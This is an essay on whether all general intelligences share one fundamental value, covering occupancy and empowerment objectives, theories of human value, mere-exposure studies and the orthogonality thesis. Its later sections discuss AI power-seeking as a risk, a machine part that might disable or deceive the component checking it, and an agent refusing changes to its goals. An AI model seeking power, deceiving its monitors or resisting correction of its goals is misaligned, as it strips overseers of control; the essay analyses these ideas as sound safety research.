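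Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that their formula is the only one in which rarer paths count for more, the measure changes smoothly, and the occupancy of a path is the sum of the occupancies of its parts. The proof shows how to measure occupancy if we care about it, but not why every agent should care about it. A woman with an hour to live has few future paths left whatever she does. If variety were her only terminal value, she would spend the hour doing as many different things as possible, with no special reason to spend most of it on the phone to her daughter.

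### The three rooms again

Suppose an agent can press any of four buttons in each room, but only the workshop's buttons do anything. The objectives then give these scores, in bits. For compression progress, the agent starts by treating all of a room's possible sensations as equally likely, and the score is how much its average surprisal falls in total as it learns.

| Objective | Closet | Workshop | Street | What the agent chooses |
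|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low surprisal | 0 | 0.63 | 4 | Closet |
| High surprisal | 0 | 0.63 | 4 | Street |
| Compression progress | 0 | 1.37 | 0 | Workshop, until it has learned what the buttons do |
| Empowerment | 0 | 1.37 | 0 | Workshop |
| Maximum occupancy, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No preference |
| Maximum occupancy, α = 1, β = 1 | 2 | 2.63 | 6 | Street |

These objectives call for different conduct in the same world, so at most one of them could be the single fundamental value of every general intelligence. Researchers have built simple agents around each one. This does not prove that a general intelligence could be built around any of them, but a theorist who favours one has to explain why the others would fail at a higher level of ability. Showing that the favoured objective produces clever behaviour is not enough, because the others do too.

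Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared three objectives in the same 5 × 5 grid world. Food appeared and disappeared at random in two opposite corners, and the agent had to visit a corner to find out whether it had any. The agent lost one unit of energy at each step and could gain 15 by eating.

The maximum occupancy agent wandered between the two corners while it had plenty of energy, and headed straight for food when it ran low. The empowerment agent mostly stayed around one corner, and so did the active inference agent, whose prior preference was the same for every situation except starvation. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also adjusted the active inference agent until it behaved about as randomly as the maximum occupancy agent and lived about as long. Even then, it made only 3.8 trips between the corners per 1,000 steps, compared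 with 13.3 for the maximum occupancy agent.

The comparison is less fair to empowerment. That agent looked only five steps ahead, so it could not take into account the second food source, eight steps away in the other corner. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did not use a longer horizon because it would have taken far more computing. They also stress that they did not tune the maximum occupancy agent to behave as it did. But they set β to 0 for simplicity, and the experiment with the pet shows how much that weight can matter.

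### Power

A less mathematical proposal is that people want power, in the sense of secure access to resources. One evolutionary biologist holds that this is the fundamental value of all animals, including humans, and that any other value can be translated into it. Natural selection favours those who leave more descendants than their rivals, so on this view nobody can have enough power. When a critic objected that the biologist was confusing power with competence, he replied that people strive for competence because it leads to power.

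Competence often leads to power, but it also helps a nurse to relieve pain. Suppose she gives a month's wages to a stranger and makes sure that nobody will ever know. The gift leaves her with fewer resources and no better reputation. The biologist could say that she may be generous because generosity usually brought our ancestors allies, but it would not follow that she is seeking allies. If he says instead that the gift must have served her power somehow, he is reasoning like the theorist who said that the mother under the truck had chosen what she valued most.

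Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI, makes a more careful case in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, where he treats seeking power and seeking empowerment as the same thing. Evolution selects for descendants, but a newborn is decades away from having any, and no brain could plan that far ahead. Empowerment is a nearer target that helps with almost any distant goal, so Cannell concludes that evolution built brains that mostly pursue it.

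He derives several human drives from this. An infant who cannot yet predict what her arms will do cannot control anything with them, so she first has to be curious. Much of an adult's influence over the future depends on other people, so adults want status. Games are fun because they offer growing control. He grants two main exceptions, sexual attraction and the group of feelings that includes love, empathy and altruism. These are large exceptions. For example, empowerment cannot explain why a mother would die to save her son, since she gives up all her future influence by doing so.

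The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the claim could mean two things. People might be born wanting empowerment and then learn that status brings it, or they might be born wanting status because status tended to empower their ancestors. Byrnes accepts the second and rejects the first, since children do things for fun long before they could know that fun will empower them. Adults, too, often don't know that what they do empowers them. A man with a reputation for revenge may find that people leave him alone, but that isn't why he loses his temper. Byrnes also cites experiments in which baby mice fled from the first approaching bird they met, before they could have learned that birds are dangerous.

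Cannell answered that an infant needs no such knowledge. A general learning signal could reward her for controlling anything that matters in her surroundings, starting with her limbs and later including what her parents believe. This is a plausible account of babbling and reaching. It explains the mice less well, because they had no time to learn, though Cannell accepts that some reactions are innate. Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about status. Byrnes thinks people differ in how much they care about status partly because of their genes, which would be odd if everyone simply learned how useful it is.

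Byrnes argues more broadly that an agent can learn to want empowerment as a means of satisfying almost any drive. He says he likes money because he has used it to get other things he likes. So when we see people gathering money, knowledge and friends, we cannot tell whether they want control for its own sake. We learn more from what they do when control competes with something else. For example, a retired couple who spend their savings on a year of sailing may think it the best year of their lives, even though they end it with fewer options.

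Cannell describes empowerment as "instrumental to all terminal values", which supports Byrnes, because empowerment can be instrumental only if there are terminal values for it to serve. Evolution or an engineer could still produce an agent that wants empowerment for its own sake, as a miser wants money, but empowerment's usefulness doesn't make it a terminal value for every agent.

The disagreement matters in practice because *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* proposes that a safe AI would only need to empower people, without learning their values in detail. Byrnes objected that such a machine would have people gather resources and never spend them. It might even try to remove their desire for friendship or beauty if that made them more powerful. Cannell agreed that empowerment stands in only for long-term goals, and said that the machine should learn people's short-term wants separately.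 He also suggested that it try to make people as powerful as possible by 2048, with no preference about how they used that power in 2049. Byrnes accepted that this version escapes his objection. It does so by leaving people free in 2049 to use their power for whatever else they value.

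## Whether human values come from one source

People are the only general intelligences whose wants we know well. If they want several things for their own sake, a general intelligence need not have a single fundamental value. (If they turned out to want only one thing, it would not follow that a machine must want it too.)

To say that human values come from one source can mean any of three things:

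- One process produced them.
- One signal in the brain carries them.
- People want only one thing for its own sake.

The first two claims could both be true of people and the third false, just as a bakery can have one oven and one till while its customers want different loaves.

### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, including copies in relatives. Biologists call this kind of success *inclusive fitness*. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why selection did not make people want fitness itself.

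He accepts that a creature could want nothing but to reproduce. Even without an appetite for food, it would eat if it knew that starving would stop it reproducing, which answers some people's objection that it would starve. It would also give up sweets as soon as they harmed its chances of reproducing, and it would never use contraception.

Selection did not produce a creature that pursues fitness itself because brains that learn from rewards came millions of years before brains that plan. An animal can learn to find more of what tastes good without being able to work out that fat eaten in autumn will help it survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. Selection therefore favoured rewards that came soon after an action and tended to predict more offspring much later. When our ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. To plan for fitness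 instead, they would have needed a concept that biologists formed only in the twentieth century, and selection could not rebuild the whole system of rewards at once.

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* proposes a test of what people want. Suppose somebody offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that will spread your genes as effectively as possible. If you wanted genetic fitness above all, you would accept. Most parents would refuse, though they love their children, and many people love adopted children who do not carry their genes.

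*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes our evolved wants as *vicarious selectors*, the psychologist Donald Campbell's term for mechanisms inside an animal that reject a bad action before it can kill the animal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. These mechanisms make mistakes, since some poisonous fruit is sweet, but selection removes animals whose mechanisms make too many. It also adds new mechanisms to the existing ones, forming what Campbell called a nested hierarchy. The later mechanisms tend to look further ahead. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while an animal that can imagine the pain walks round the bush.

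According to Heylighen, this system never adds everything up into one utility function, because each selector handles its own part of a problem on its own timescale. In people, he thinks, the selectors settle conflicts through something like a discussion in conscious thought. He asserts this more than he demonstrates it. A thirsty deer that sees a lion at the water hole has to go forward or stay back, so its thirst and fear must affect each other. Fear could override thirst whenever a lion came within a certain distance, which would not require a sum. But even if the deer's brain did compute a sum, water and safety would be separate terms in it, and the deer would want neither as a means to having offspring.

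*On Evolved Values* argues that if evolution continues, our descendants will mainly value reproduction. This could be right. Contraception has weakened the link between wanting sex and having children, so selection may now favour people who want children for their own sake. *Thou Art Godshatter* also allows that a billion more years of selection might produce creatures who want only fitness. But these would be changes in what people want, so they give no reason to think that people want only fitness now.

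### Reward, concepts and culture

Even if natural selection gave us many wants, the brain might express them all in one signal. The obvious candidate is dopamine, a chemical that a few small regions of the brain release when things go better than expected. Beren Millidge gives dopamine a large part in his account of human values, together with the concepts people learn and the culture they learn them from.

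In his account, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn by trial and error to repeat whatever was followed by dopamine. The cortex learns to predict what the person will see and hear, including what other people will say. In the process, it forms concepts such as honesty and selfishness. The front part of the cortex draws on both systems to make plans.

Food, water and warmth bring strong rewards, but these give a warm, well-fed woman little guidance on whether to visit her aunt on Sunday. Millidge thinks she then asks herself what she *should* do, and answers largely from her culture's idea of a good niece. She may imagine what a good niece would do and do it, without any reward signal. Or the idea may have become rewarding in itself, because adults praised her for being kind and used the word "kind" alongside "good". Thinking of a kind act would then release dopamine,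 which strengthens the habit.

Concepts can also change how the older systems respond, which is why we fear a snake but not a photograph of one. Approval also spreads between concepts the brain has learned to associate. A man who likes a party's tax policy and always hears about it alongside the party's railway policy may come to like the railway policy too, although neither implies the other.

If Millidge is right, dopamine trains much of the system, but people can act on some of their values without it. Even where dopamine does represent a value, it works as a common unit, like pounds on a bank statement. A customer's rent, concert ticket and gift to charity are all listed in pounds, but that doesn't show that she wanted only pounds, and we have to look at what she spent them on to find out what she wanted.

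Millidge also argues that his account explains why people behave unlike maximisers of a utility function. People often don't know what they want, they contradict themselves, and a conversation can change their values. These facts are weaker evidence against a single value than they seem, because a woman who wanted only happiness might be just as unsure what would make her happy and might change her mind just as often.

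### Monism and pluralism

Monists hold that only one thing is valuable for its own sake, and value pluralists hold that several things are. Mill was a monist about happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. Critics called this a philosophy fit for pigs. Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, and that people who know the pleasures of both mind and body prefer those of the mind. Moore objected that if one of two equally large pleasures is better, something other than pleasure must make it better. Mill could reply that quality is a feature of the pleasure itself, as pitch is a feature of a sound. But he would then have two standards, amount and quality, and would need some way to weigh them against each other.

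Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument against the view that only experiences matter to us. Nozick imagines a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. He expects most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have the experience of it.

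People might refuse to enter Nozick's machine for other reasons, such as fear that it will break down. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by asking people whether they would leave such a machine if they learned they were already in one. Many chose to stay. So part of the reluctance to enter may come from a preference for the life one is used to.

Explaining every case this way is harder. Suppose a father must choose between two futures, and will forget having chosen. In one, his daughter recovers from an illness but he believes she died. In the other, she dies but he believes she recovered. Many parents would choose her recovery, even though it gives them the worse experience. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* uses thought experiments from moral philosophy to support the broader conclusion that human values are complex and hard to specify.

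The wiki entry *complexity of value* supports pluralism with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things many people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. A monist can answer that these are all means to happiness. To test this, the entry suggests looking for other ways to produce the same happiness. Giving people a little more freedom often makes them a little happier, so a machine with limited power whose only goal was their happiness might well promote freedom. A much more powerful machine could instead create huge numbers of brains and keep them as happy as possible, with no freedom. If we object to the missing freedom, we do not value freedom only as a means to happiness.

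Some monists would accept all this as a description of human psychology and still say that only pleasure is *worth* wanting. A comment on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* notes that complex values fit well with the view that value depends on what humans are like, since humans are complicated. Someone who thinks that value does not depend on human minds may expect it to be simpler. But these monists' view does not support the claim that one value governs every general intelligence, because they accept that several values in fact govern people.

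W. D. Ross argued for a pluralism of duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). His list included keeping promises, repairing harm one has done, showing gratitude, distributing goods justly, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring people. Each counts for or against an act, and none always outweighs the others. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it to help somebody else would produce 1,001, counting all side effects. A monist who says we should always produce the most good must say we should break the promise. Ross found this plainly wrong, though he agreed we should break a trivial promise to prevent a serious accident.

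A monist can ask how Ross knows that. If keeping a promise and preventing an accident have nothing in common, on what scale does one outweigh the other? Heylighen illustrates the practical difficulty with a buyer who cares about 24 things and has to decide whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety, or one and a half times as much, or whether the two combine in some way other than addition. If everything we care about were really an amount of happiness, we could apparently choose the largest amount.

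However, the monist needs numbers that are just as hard to find, because he has to know how much sustainability and safety each add to happiness. People can also compare things without first converting them into a common substance. For example, almost anyone would say directly that losing a leg is worse than missing lunch with a friend. A man who trades truth against friendship at a steady rate has a scale for comparing them, but that scale is only a record of his trades.

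Pluralists add that if people valued only one thing, choosing the option with more of it should leave them nothing to regret. A woman who takes a £20 note instead of a £10 note has lost nothing. If she misses her daughter's school play to look after her sick father, she may be sure she chose rightly and still have lost something that caring for him did not give her. A monist can reply that she lost one pleasure and gained a different one. But if pleasure were all she wanted, the larger pleasure should make up for the smaller one as completely as the £20 note makes up for the £10 note.

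Pluralism does make machines harder to design. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley draws on impossibility theorems from ethics to argue that utility functions are problematic when a system has to pursue objectives that do not reduce to one another. A designer could still write a utility function with several terms, but she would have to decide how to combine them, and people disagree about that. This difficulty is a good reason to wish monism were true, but it isn't evidence for monism.

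### Principles fitted to their conclusions

*Fake Utility Functions* argues that people who propose one master principle usually already hold the conclusions they claim to derive from it. For example, some people recommended complexity because it would protect a mother's love. If they had valued only complexity, they would have said that her love would matter less if it became simpler. Similarly, someone who says that familiarity is our only value should be willing to say that an old friend matters only because she is predictable, and that a more predictable stranger would be better.

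A principle can fit conclusions we already hold and still be true. Newton fitted his law of gravitation to orbits that astronomers already knew, but the law also let them predict when a comet would return. We could come to trust a principle of value in the same way, if it predicted wants that nobody used in constructing it. One commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* recommends compressing your own morality into as few principles as possible and seeing where they fail. When they do, he often prefers to change his morality rather than the principles. This may be a good way to decide what to value, but it doesn't show that he valued only those few things before he started.

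*complexity of value* offers a mathematical reason to expect that no simple principle will capture human values. Suppose that describing everything people value takes 1,000 bytes. Because there are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, at most about one in 255 of all 1,000-byte strings can be shortened by even a single byte. But this applies only to strings picked at random, and human values are not random. The 1,000 digits in which a woman noticed a repeating pattern of five would also have seemed unlikely to be compressible before she noticed it.

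The entry's imagined conversation with a machine is more persuasive. Someone asks the machine to create worthwhile happiness, and it proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After they correct it, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a convincing simulation. They explain that friendships should be real, and it asks what makes a friendship good. Each correction expresses a want that the machine could not have worked out from the earlier ones. If the corrections all came from one simple value, the machine should eventually be able to predict the next one.

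### Leaving out boredom

Yudkowsky also holds that human values are *fragile*, meaning that a future lacking just one of them could lose nearly everything we care about. In *Value is Fragile* he imagines a powerful mind that has almost all our values but lacks boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and repeats it until the end of time.

Suppose a woman has 100 hours and 100 one-hour pieces of music, and hearing a piece *n* times is worth 10√*n* to her because repetition bores her. Hearing each piece once is worth about 1,000 in total. A machine that doesn't account for boredom counts every hearing as if it were the first. If her favourite piece is worth 10.1 on first hearing, the machine plays it 100 times, for a predicted total of 1,010. To her, this is worth only 101, about a tenth of what she could have had. With a million hours and a million pieces, she would get about a thousandth,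 so the same omission loses a larger share of the possible value when the machine has more to work with.

This example depends on boredom affecting the value of everything else. If the machine had left out her liking for gardens instead, she would have lost the gardens and kept the music. So *complexity of value* goes too far if it means that losing any 50 of the 1,000 bytes would destroy all the value. Its own example is a machine that omits the requirement for a conscious observer, and that requirement, like boredom, affects everything else. *Value is Fragile* allows that some omissions would do less damage.

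Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored the way humans do. It has to try new things to find better options, but only while it is likely to find them. After that, most possible agents would keep repeating the best thing they had found. People get tired of their favourite song even when they don't expect to find a better one, so human boredom is more than a means to finding good things.

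### How much people like the familiar

The classic evidence that people like what is familiar comes from *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968). In one experiment, 72 people learned to pronounce invented words that they took to be Turkish, seeing some once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. They then guessed, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each word meant something bad or good, including words they had never seen. Different people saw different words most often, so the words themselves could not explain why familiar ones were rated better. Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-looking characters, which people only looked at, and with photographs of men, whom they rated by how much they might like them.

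| Material | Average rating, never seen | Average rating, seen 25 times |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words | 2.56 | 3.61 |
| Characters | 2.67 | 3.78 |
| Men's faces | 2.79 | 3.61 |

The midpoint of the scale is 3, so repetition moved the average from slightly bad to slightly good. Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 5 exposures to 10 added about as much as going from 1 to 2. Someone who thinks we value low surprisal should expect this, because a word that appears *n* times in the experiment's 86 trials has a surprisal of log₂(86/*n*), and each doubling of *n* removes one bit. Surprisal falls from 6.4 bits for a word seen once to 1.8 bits for a word seen 25 times.

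Later work supports the effect but shows its limits. Bornstein (1989), in *Exposure and Affect*, reviewed two decades of experiments and found that the size of the effect depended on factors such as the type of material, its complexity, how long people saw it and the maximum number of repetitions. The average correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26, which on the usual reading accounts for about 7% of the variation in liking. That is a small share for something supposed to be our only value, especially since many of the experiments used material like nonsense words, which gives people few other reasons to prefer one item to another. The British Psychological Society also reports on a study of faces that did not find the effect, though the researchers suspected that people were reluctant to say they disliked somebody because of their face.

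Liking can also fall with further repetition. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, analysed 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking typically rises and then declines. Such a curve has a positive slope and a negative squared term, as in

liking = *bn* − *cn*²

which peaks at *n* = *b*/2*c*. A logarithmic curve like Zajonc's never turns down.

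How liking changes with repetition depends on the material and on how people encounter it, so liking doesn't always peak after the same number of exposures. In Zajonc's work, ratings were still above neutral after 25 exposures. Montoya and colleagues found that liking rose and then fell for visual material such as pictures but not, overall, for sounds. In Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner's music experiments, people who listened closely to the most realistic pieces liked them more at first and then less, while people who heard music in the background preferred whatever they had heard most often. If people valued only familiarity, the close listeners should have kept liking the music more, since they could predict it better each time.

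People and animals also tend to look at new things rather than familiar ones. Zajonc denied that this shows a liking for novelty. He cited experiments by Albert Harrison in which the items people explored most were the ones other people liked least, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.69. He suggested that an animal examines a new object to find out whether it is dangerous. If so, a liking for the familiar looks like one of Campbell's vicarious selectors, with familiarity as a rough sign of safety. People might still enjoy the familiar for its own sake, as they enjoy sugar, but they would also have to care about danger.

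Zajonc claimed only that exposure increases liking when nothing good or bad comes with it. If the same dog bites a postman every morning, the dog becomes more familiar and the postman likes it less. Worley could explain the dislike by the postman's fixed expectation that his skin will stay unbroken, but not by how often he has met the dog.

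## The orthogonality thesis and the arguments for it

Bostrom thinks a highly intelligent mind could want none of the several things people want for their own sake. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning anything an agent might want for its own sake. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, with a possible agent at almost every point.

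Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill in finding means to ends, so having an odd goal does not make an agent less intelligent. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a mild one on Monday, although he will suffer as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man may still be excellent at finding means to his ends, such as choosing a surgeon.

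### Three claims with one name

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a mind could combine high intelligence with almost any goal. Bostrom defends this claim, and adds in a footnote that it does not imply that designers could easily give a superintelligent machine the goal they choose.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry by Yudkowsky in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, holds the stronger view that an agent need be no more complicated or inefficient than its goal requires. Some goals are impossible for any agent. For example, nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much we paid them. The strong claim rules out any handicap beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. It would be false, for instance, if a machine could keep wanting paperclips only because it wasn't intelligent enough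 to notice that they are pointless.

In the comments on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called 99% confidence in the thesis far too high. Yudkowsky would count the thesis as true if a paperclip maker could think with about 95% of the efficiency of any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter test, in which the efficiency gap must shrink towards zero as systems improve, but he thought 99% confidence was too high even if 50% efficiency were enough. He also thought that if a highly efficient mind could not have some goal, that goal was more likely to be human values than paperclips. For instance, a system that retrains itself might only be able to keep goals defined by what it senses, in which case the failure of the thesis would be bad news.

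The last claim is that goals and intelligence are uncorrelated among the minds we will actually get. The word "orthogonal" suggests this, because statisticians often use it for uncorrelated variables. But a goal that is possible and easy to build could still be rare. Painting a nursery black is no harder than painting it yellow, yet few nurseries are black, because parents choose the colour. Bostrom himself expects some pattern, since he thinks a machine that counts sand would be easier to build than one with human values, and that a very simple mind may be unable to hold complex motives. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, begins his defence of the thesis with a list of scientists that runs from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton. The list shows that not all clever people are kind, but a few famous examples are not enough to establish whether intelligence and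 goals are correlated.

These differences matter for arguments about AI risk. If the possibility claim holds for minds that people could build, we can't dismiss the risk on the grounds that any superintelligent machine would have to be good. The claim also offers some hope, as Arbital points out, because a kind machine would be possible too. The difficulty claim matters if machines with different goals compete, since a kind machine would tend to lose if kindness made it much less capable.

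An argument that disaster is likely needs more than either claim. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), sets out one such argument:

1. Power is useful for most final goals, so capable agents tend to seek it.
2. Developers cannot be very confident, before they release an agent, that they have trained this tendency out of it.
3. An agent with superhuman abilities that sought power could be catastrophic for humanity.

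The orthogonality thesis supports the second premise because it means that an intelligent agent need not care about human welfare or dislike power. But the premise also requires that alignment is hard, and Tarsney says this is unclear.

Even a complete lack of correlation between intelligence and goals would not by itself make disaster likely. In that case, if 95 in every 100 weak systems had acceptable goals, 95 in every 100 powerful systems would too. The other five might do great harm, but we can't estimate how many such systems there would be without knowing how machines come to have goals, which no version of the thesis explains.

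### Hume's argument

Hume held that reason finds means and does not set ends. Applied to intelligence, his view gives this argument:

1. Beliefs alone never lead anyone to act, because action also needs a desire.
2. Intelligence improves an agent's beliefs and its reasoning from them.
3. So an agent does not acquire any particular desire just by becoming more intelligent.

Hume says, in a line that Arbital quotes, that it is not against reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Someone with this preference could still predict accurately what would destroy the world. Hume also noticed that writers on morality move, without explanation, from what is the case to what ought to be. "The sun is shining" does not imply that I ought to go outside unless I add a premise like "it is better to be warm than cold".

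Some philosophers reject the first premise because they think that anyone who fully understands that an act is wrong must have some motive not to do it. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if they are right. A machine might have another desire strong enough to outweigh the moral one. It might be very good at planning without forming those moral beliefs. Or it might be so unlike us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, although it still steers events towards some outcome.

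Arbital's argument requires a weaker claim than Hume's. It requires only that we can answer some factual questions without first deciding what is good, such as "How many paperclips would this factory make in a year?" and "Which factory would make the most?"

Hume's argument concerns what reason does by itself, so it leaves room for learning to change our goals in other ways. A man who learns Italian for his job may come to love Italian opera. He would not have come to love it without learning the language, even though he did not deduce that love from the grammar. The argument therefore supports the possibility claim much better than the claim that goals and intelligence are uncorrelated.

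### The same search with a different goal

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares now rest the thesis mainly on an argument about how one could construct a mind. They restated it in 2025 in *Orthogonality*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies their book on superintelligence. Their example is a machine that makes tiny titanium cubes:

1. People could work out how to make enormous numbers of cubes if somebody paid them enough.
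2. To do this, they would answer factual questions about how many cubes each plan would produce.
3. A machine could answer the same questions and simply carry out the plan with the highest number.
4. So a machine could pursue cubes for their own sake as skilfully as people would pursue them for money.

We can see how this works on a small map. A van full of medicine is parked at a depot. From the depot it is 2 minutes to the bridge and 4 to the market. From the bridge it is 1 minute to the market and 8 to the hospital. From the market it is 4 minutes to the hospital and 6 to the rubbish dump. The dump is 1 minute from the hospital.

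The van's route-finder records the shortest time it has found to each place. At each step, it checks whether driving through the nearest unexamined place gives a quicker way to anywhere else. It stops when the nearest unexamined place is the destination.

| Place examined | Bridge | Market | Hospital | Dump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| Bridge | 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| Market | 2 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
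| Hospital | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |

If somebody types in "hospital", the program stops after examining the market and sends the van by the quickest route, over the bridge and through the market, which takes 7 minutes. If somebody types in "dump", it examines the hospital too and finds the quickest route, which takes 8 minutes. This search takes one more step because the dump is further away, not because throwing away medicine is senseless. The quickest route to the dump goes past the hospital, so the program has to find the quickest route to the hospital as well.

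Millidge relied on the same point when he counted error-minimising machines as an example of the thesis, because they pursue whatever state their designer specifies.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the argument against people who feel that a brilliant machine would find cubes boring and do something better. A man who has to sell cubes to feed his family does not quit because cubes are dull, unless another job would feed them equally well. A machine that chooses whatever leads to the most cubes has no reason to quit either. It might understand human morality well enough to excel in an ethics exam, just as the route-finder can find the way to the hospital. If Anyone Builds It also makes clear that this argument does not show which goals are easy to put into a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares think present training methods tend to produce strange and unintended goals, but they treat this as a separate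 argument.

The construction argument for the thesis is stronger than the argument from the number of possible minds. The latter starts from the fact that there are 2^1,000,000 descriptions a million bits long, so it seems that some of them must describe a mind with any property we like. Arbital concedes that this reasoning is weakened by an objection: it would also apply to minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, which might be much less capable. The construction argument is less vulnerable to this objection because a route-finder given a new destination still adds correctly, while one that adds 2 and 1 incorrectly will make mistakes wherever it is going.

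In the map analogy, somebody typed in the van's destination, but a neural network usually has no place to type a goal, so any goals it has were acquired in training. Suppose a program learned where to drive from examples in which the hospital always had the largest car park in town. It may have learned to drive to hospitals or to large car parks, and its developers could not correct it by changing one word.

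The route-finder's map also never changes, whereas a more capable mind would revise its concepts. Suppose the hospital closes and is replaced by three clinics and a company that posts drugs to patients. A machine whose goal is to deliver medicine to the hospital must now decide what counts as a hospital, and its old goal may not specify the answer. Bostrom notes that an agent whose picture of the world changes may have to translate its goal into new terms. This is a gap in the argument, but it does not favour one goal over another. A machine whose goal was to take the medicine to the dump would face the same problem if the council replaced the dump with an incinerator.

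Another difficulty is that the argument starts with a mind that can already plan. A critic might say that a paperclip maker with no curiosity would fall behind in science. Arbital answers that if we can see that studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, so can the machine. This is convincing for a machine that is already as clever as we are, but less so for one that still has to learn. An infant, for example, needs some reason to wave her arms before she can know what they are for. Heylighen likewise objects that what an evolved creature learns depends on what it needs, so its intelligence is never free of values.

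### From ideal agents to machines people could build

Armstrong argues for the thesis in three steps, starting with agents that nobody could build. His main example is AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that collects as much reward as possible but can't run on any real computer. AIXI would work equally well whatever earned the reward, so one could tie the reward to any measurable goal.

Armstrong extends the argument to the real world by imagining an agent with unlimited resources that tries to design an ordinary machine sharing its goal. If the agent could succeed, such a machine is possible. Anyone who thinks no efficient machine could have a certain goal must therefore believe that this designer would fail, and that a human society would also fail, even if it were eager to build the machine and had a million years and vast resources. He finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

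They are strong, but his starting point covers fewer goals than it seems to. Arbital acknowledges that an agent like AIXI can care only about what it senses, such as a reward signal, and that making one care about creating diamonds in the world would not be easy. If we rewarded it whenever its camera showed paperclips, a photograph of paperclips would earn the reward just as well, as it did for Petersen's program.

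Armstrong next considers machines about as capable as people. If a machine has a separate utility function, its designers can replace that function with another. Brains and neural networks have no separate utility function, so Armstrong argues from the range of human goals. People have been saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists, and he thinks that if we could build a human-level machine at all, we could give it any goal that some human has had.

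Armstrong extends the range of possible goals by pointing out that people will do almost anything as a means to an end. A man with a gun to his head will fill in forms all day or put sharks into tanks. Armstrong suggests combining the roles of gunman and hostage in one machine. A simple part would check whether the machine was getting closer to some goal, and would punish the clever part if it was not. The clever part would care only about avoiding punishment, but the machine as a whole would work towards the goal.

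But a clever hostage also looks for a way to take the gun, and the clever part of this machine might learn to disable or deceive the part that checks on it. Armstrong expects that a humanlike hostage would soon adopt the gunman's goal, as some real hostages have done. If Armstrong is wrong, the machine has the intended goal only while the simple part stays in control.

Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable when applied to superhuman machines. People would probably reach these through a long process, such as machines designing better machines, which might put some kinds of goal out of reach or lead every superhuman machine to one of a few goals. He considers the second possibility very unlikely, because designers who saw their machines drifting towards some common goal would try to stop it. Wicked designers, for example, would do their best to build a machine that did not care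 about morality. He also quotes a commentator who doubted that a chess computer would start feeding the hungry if it became good enough at chess.

His best argument for this step involves an *oracle*, a superhuman machine that accurately answers questions about what would happen. Suppose we connect it to a human-level machine whose goal is to make paperclips. This machine uses the oracle to predict the result of each of its plans, then carries out the one that yields the most paperclips. Together, the two are a superhuman paperclip maker. Any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, and it would be strange if it lost this ability whenever somebody changed what the predictions were used for.

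The argument assumes that the oracle answers honestly, whatever its own goals. The human-level machine must also think of good plans to ask about, unless the oracle suggests them. Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, not to have proved it. He says its main practical lesson is that designers can't count on intelligence to provide good goals.

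### Exceptions

Armstrong admits that the thesis "taken literally, is false". For instance, an agent that wanted above all to be less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. An agent also could not function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needed twenty years each time it checked the goal.

Arbital also excludes goals about the agent's own motives, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. A goal like this specifies how the agent must think as well as what it must bring about, so the construction argument does not cover it. Some ordinary human goals are similar, such as wanting to give to charity out of love rather than for praise.

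None of these exceptions supports the view that every intelligence must share one value, because they still allow goals as different as counting sand, curing disease and calculating the digits of pi.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Yudkowsky doubts that an agent with a strange goal would later drop it, and he illustrates why with a story about Gandhi. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees that he would then kill people, and he now wants them to live. A machine that wanted paperclips would similarly refuse to become one that wanted human welfare, because it would expect fewer paperclips as a result.

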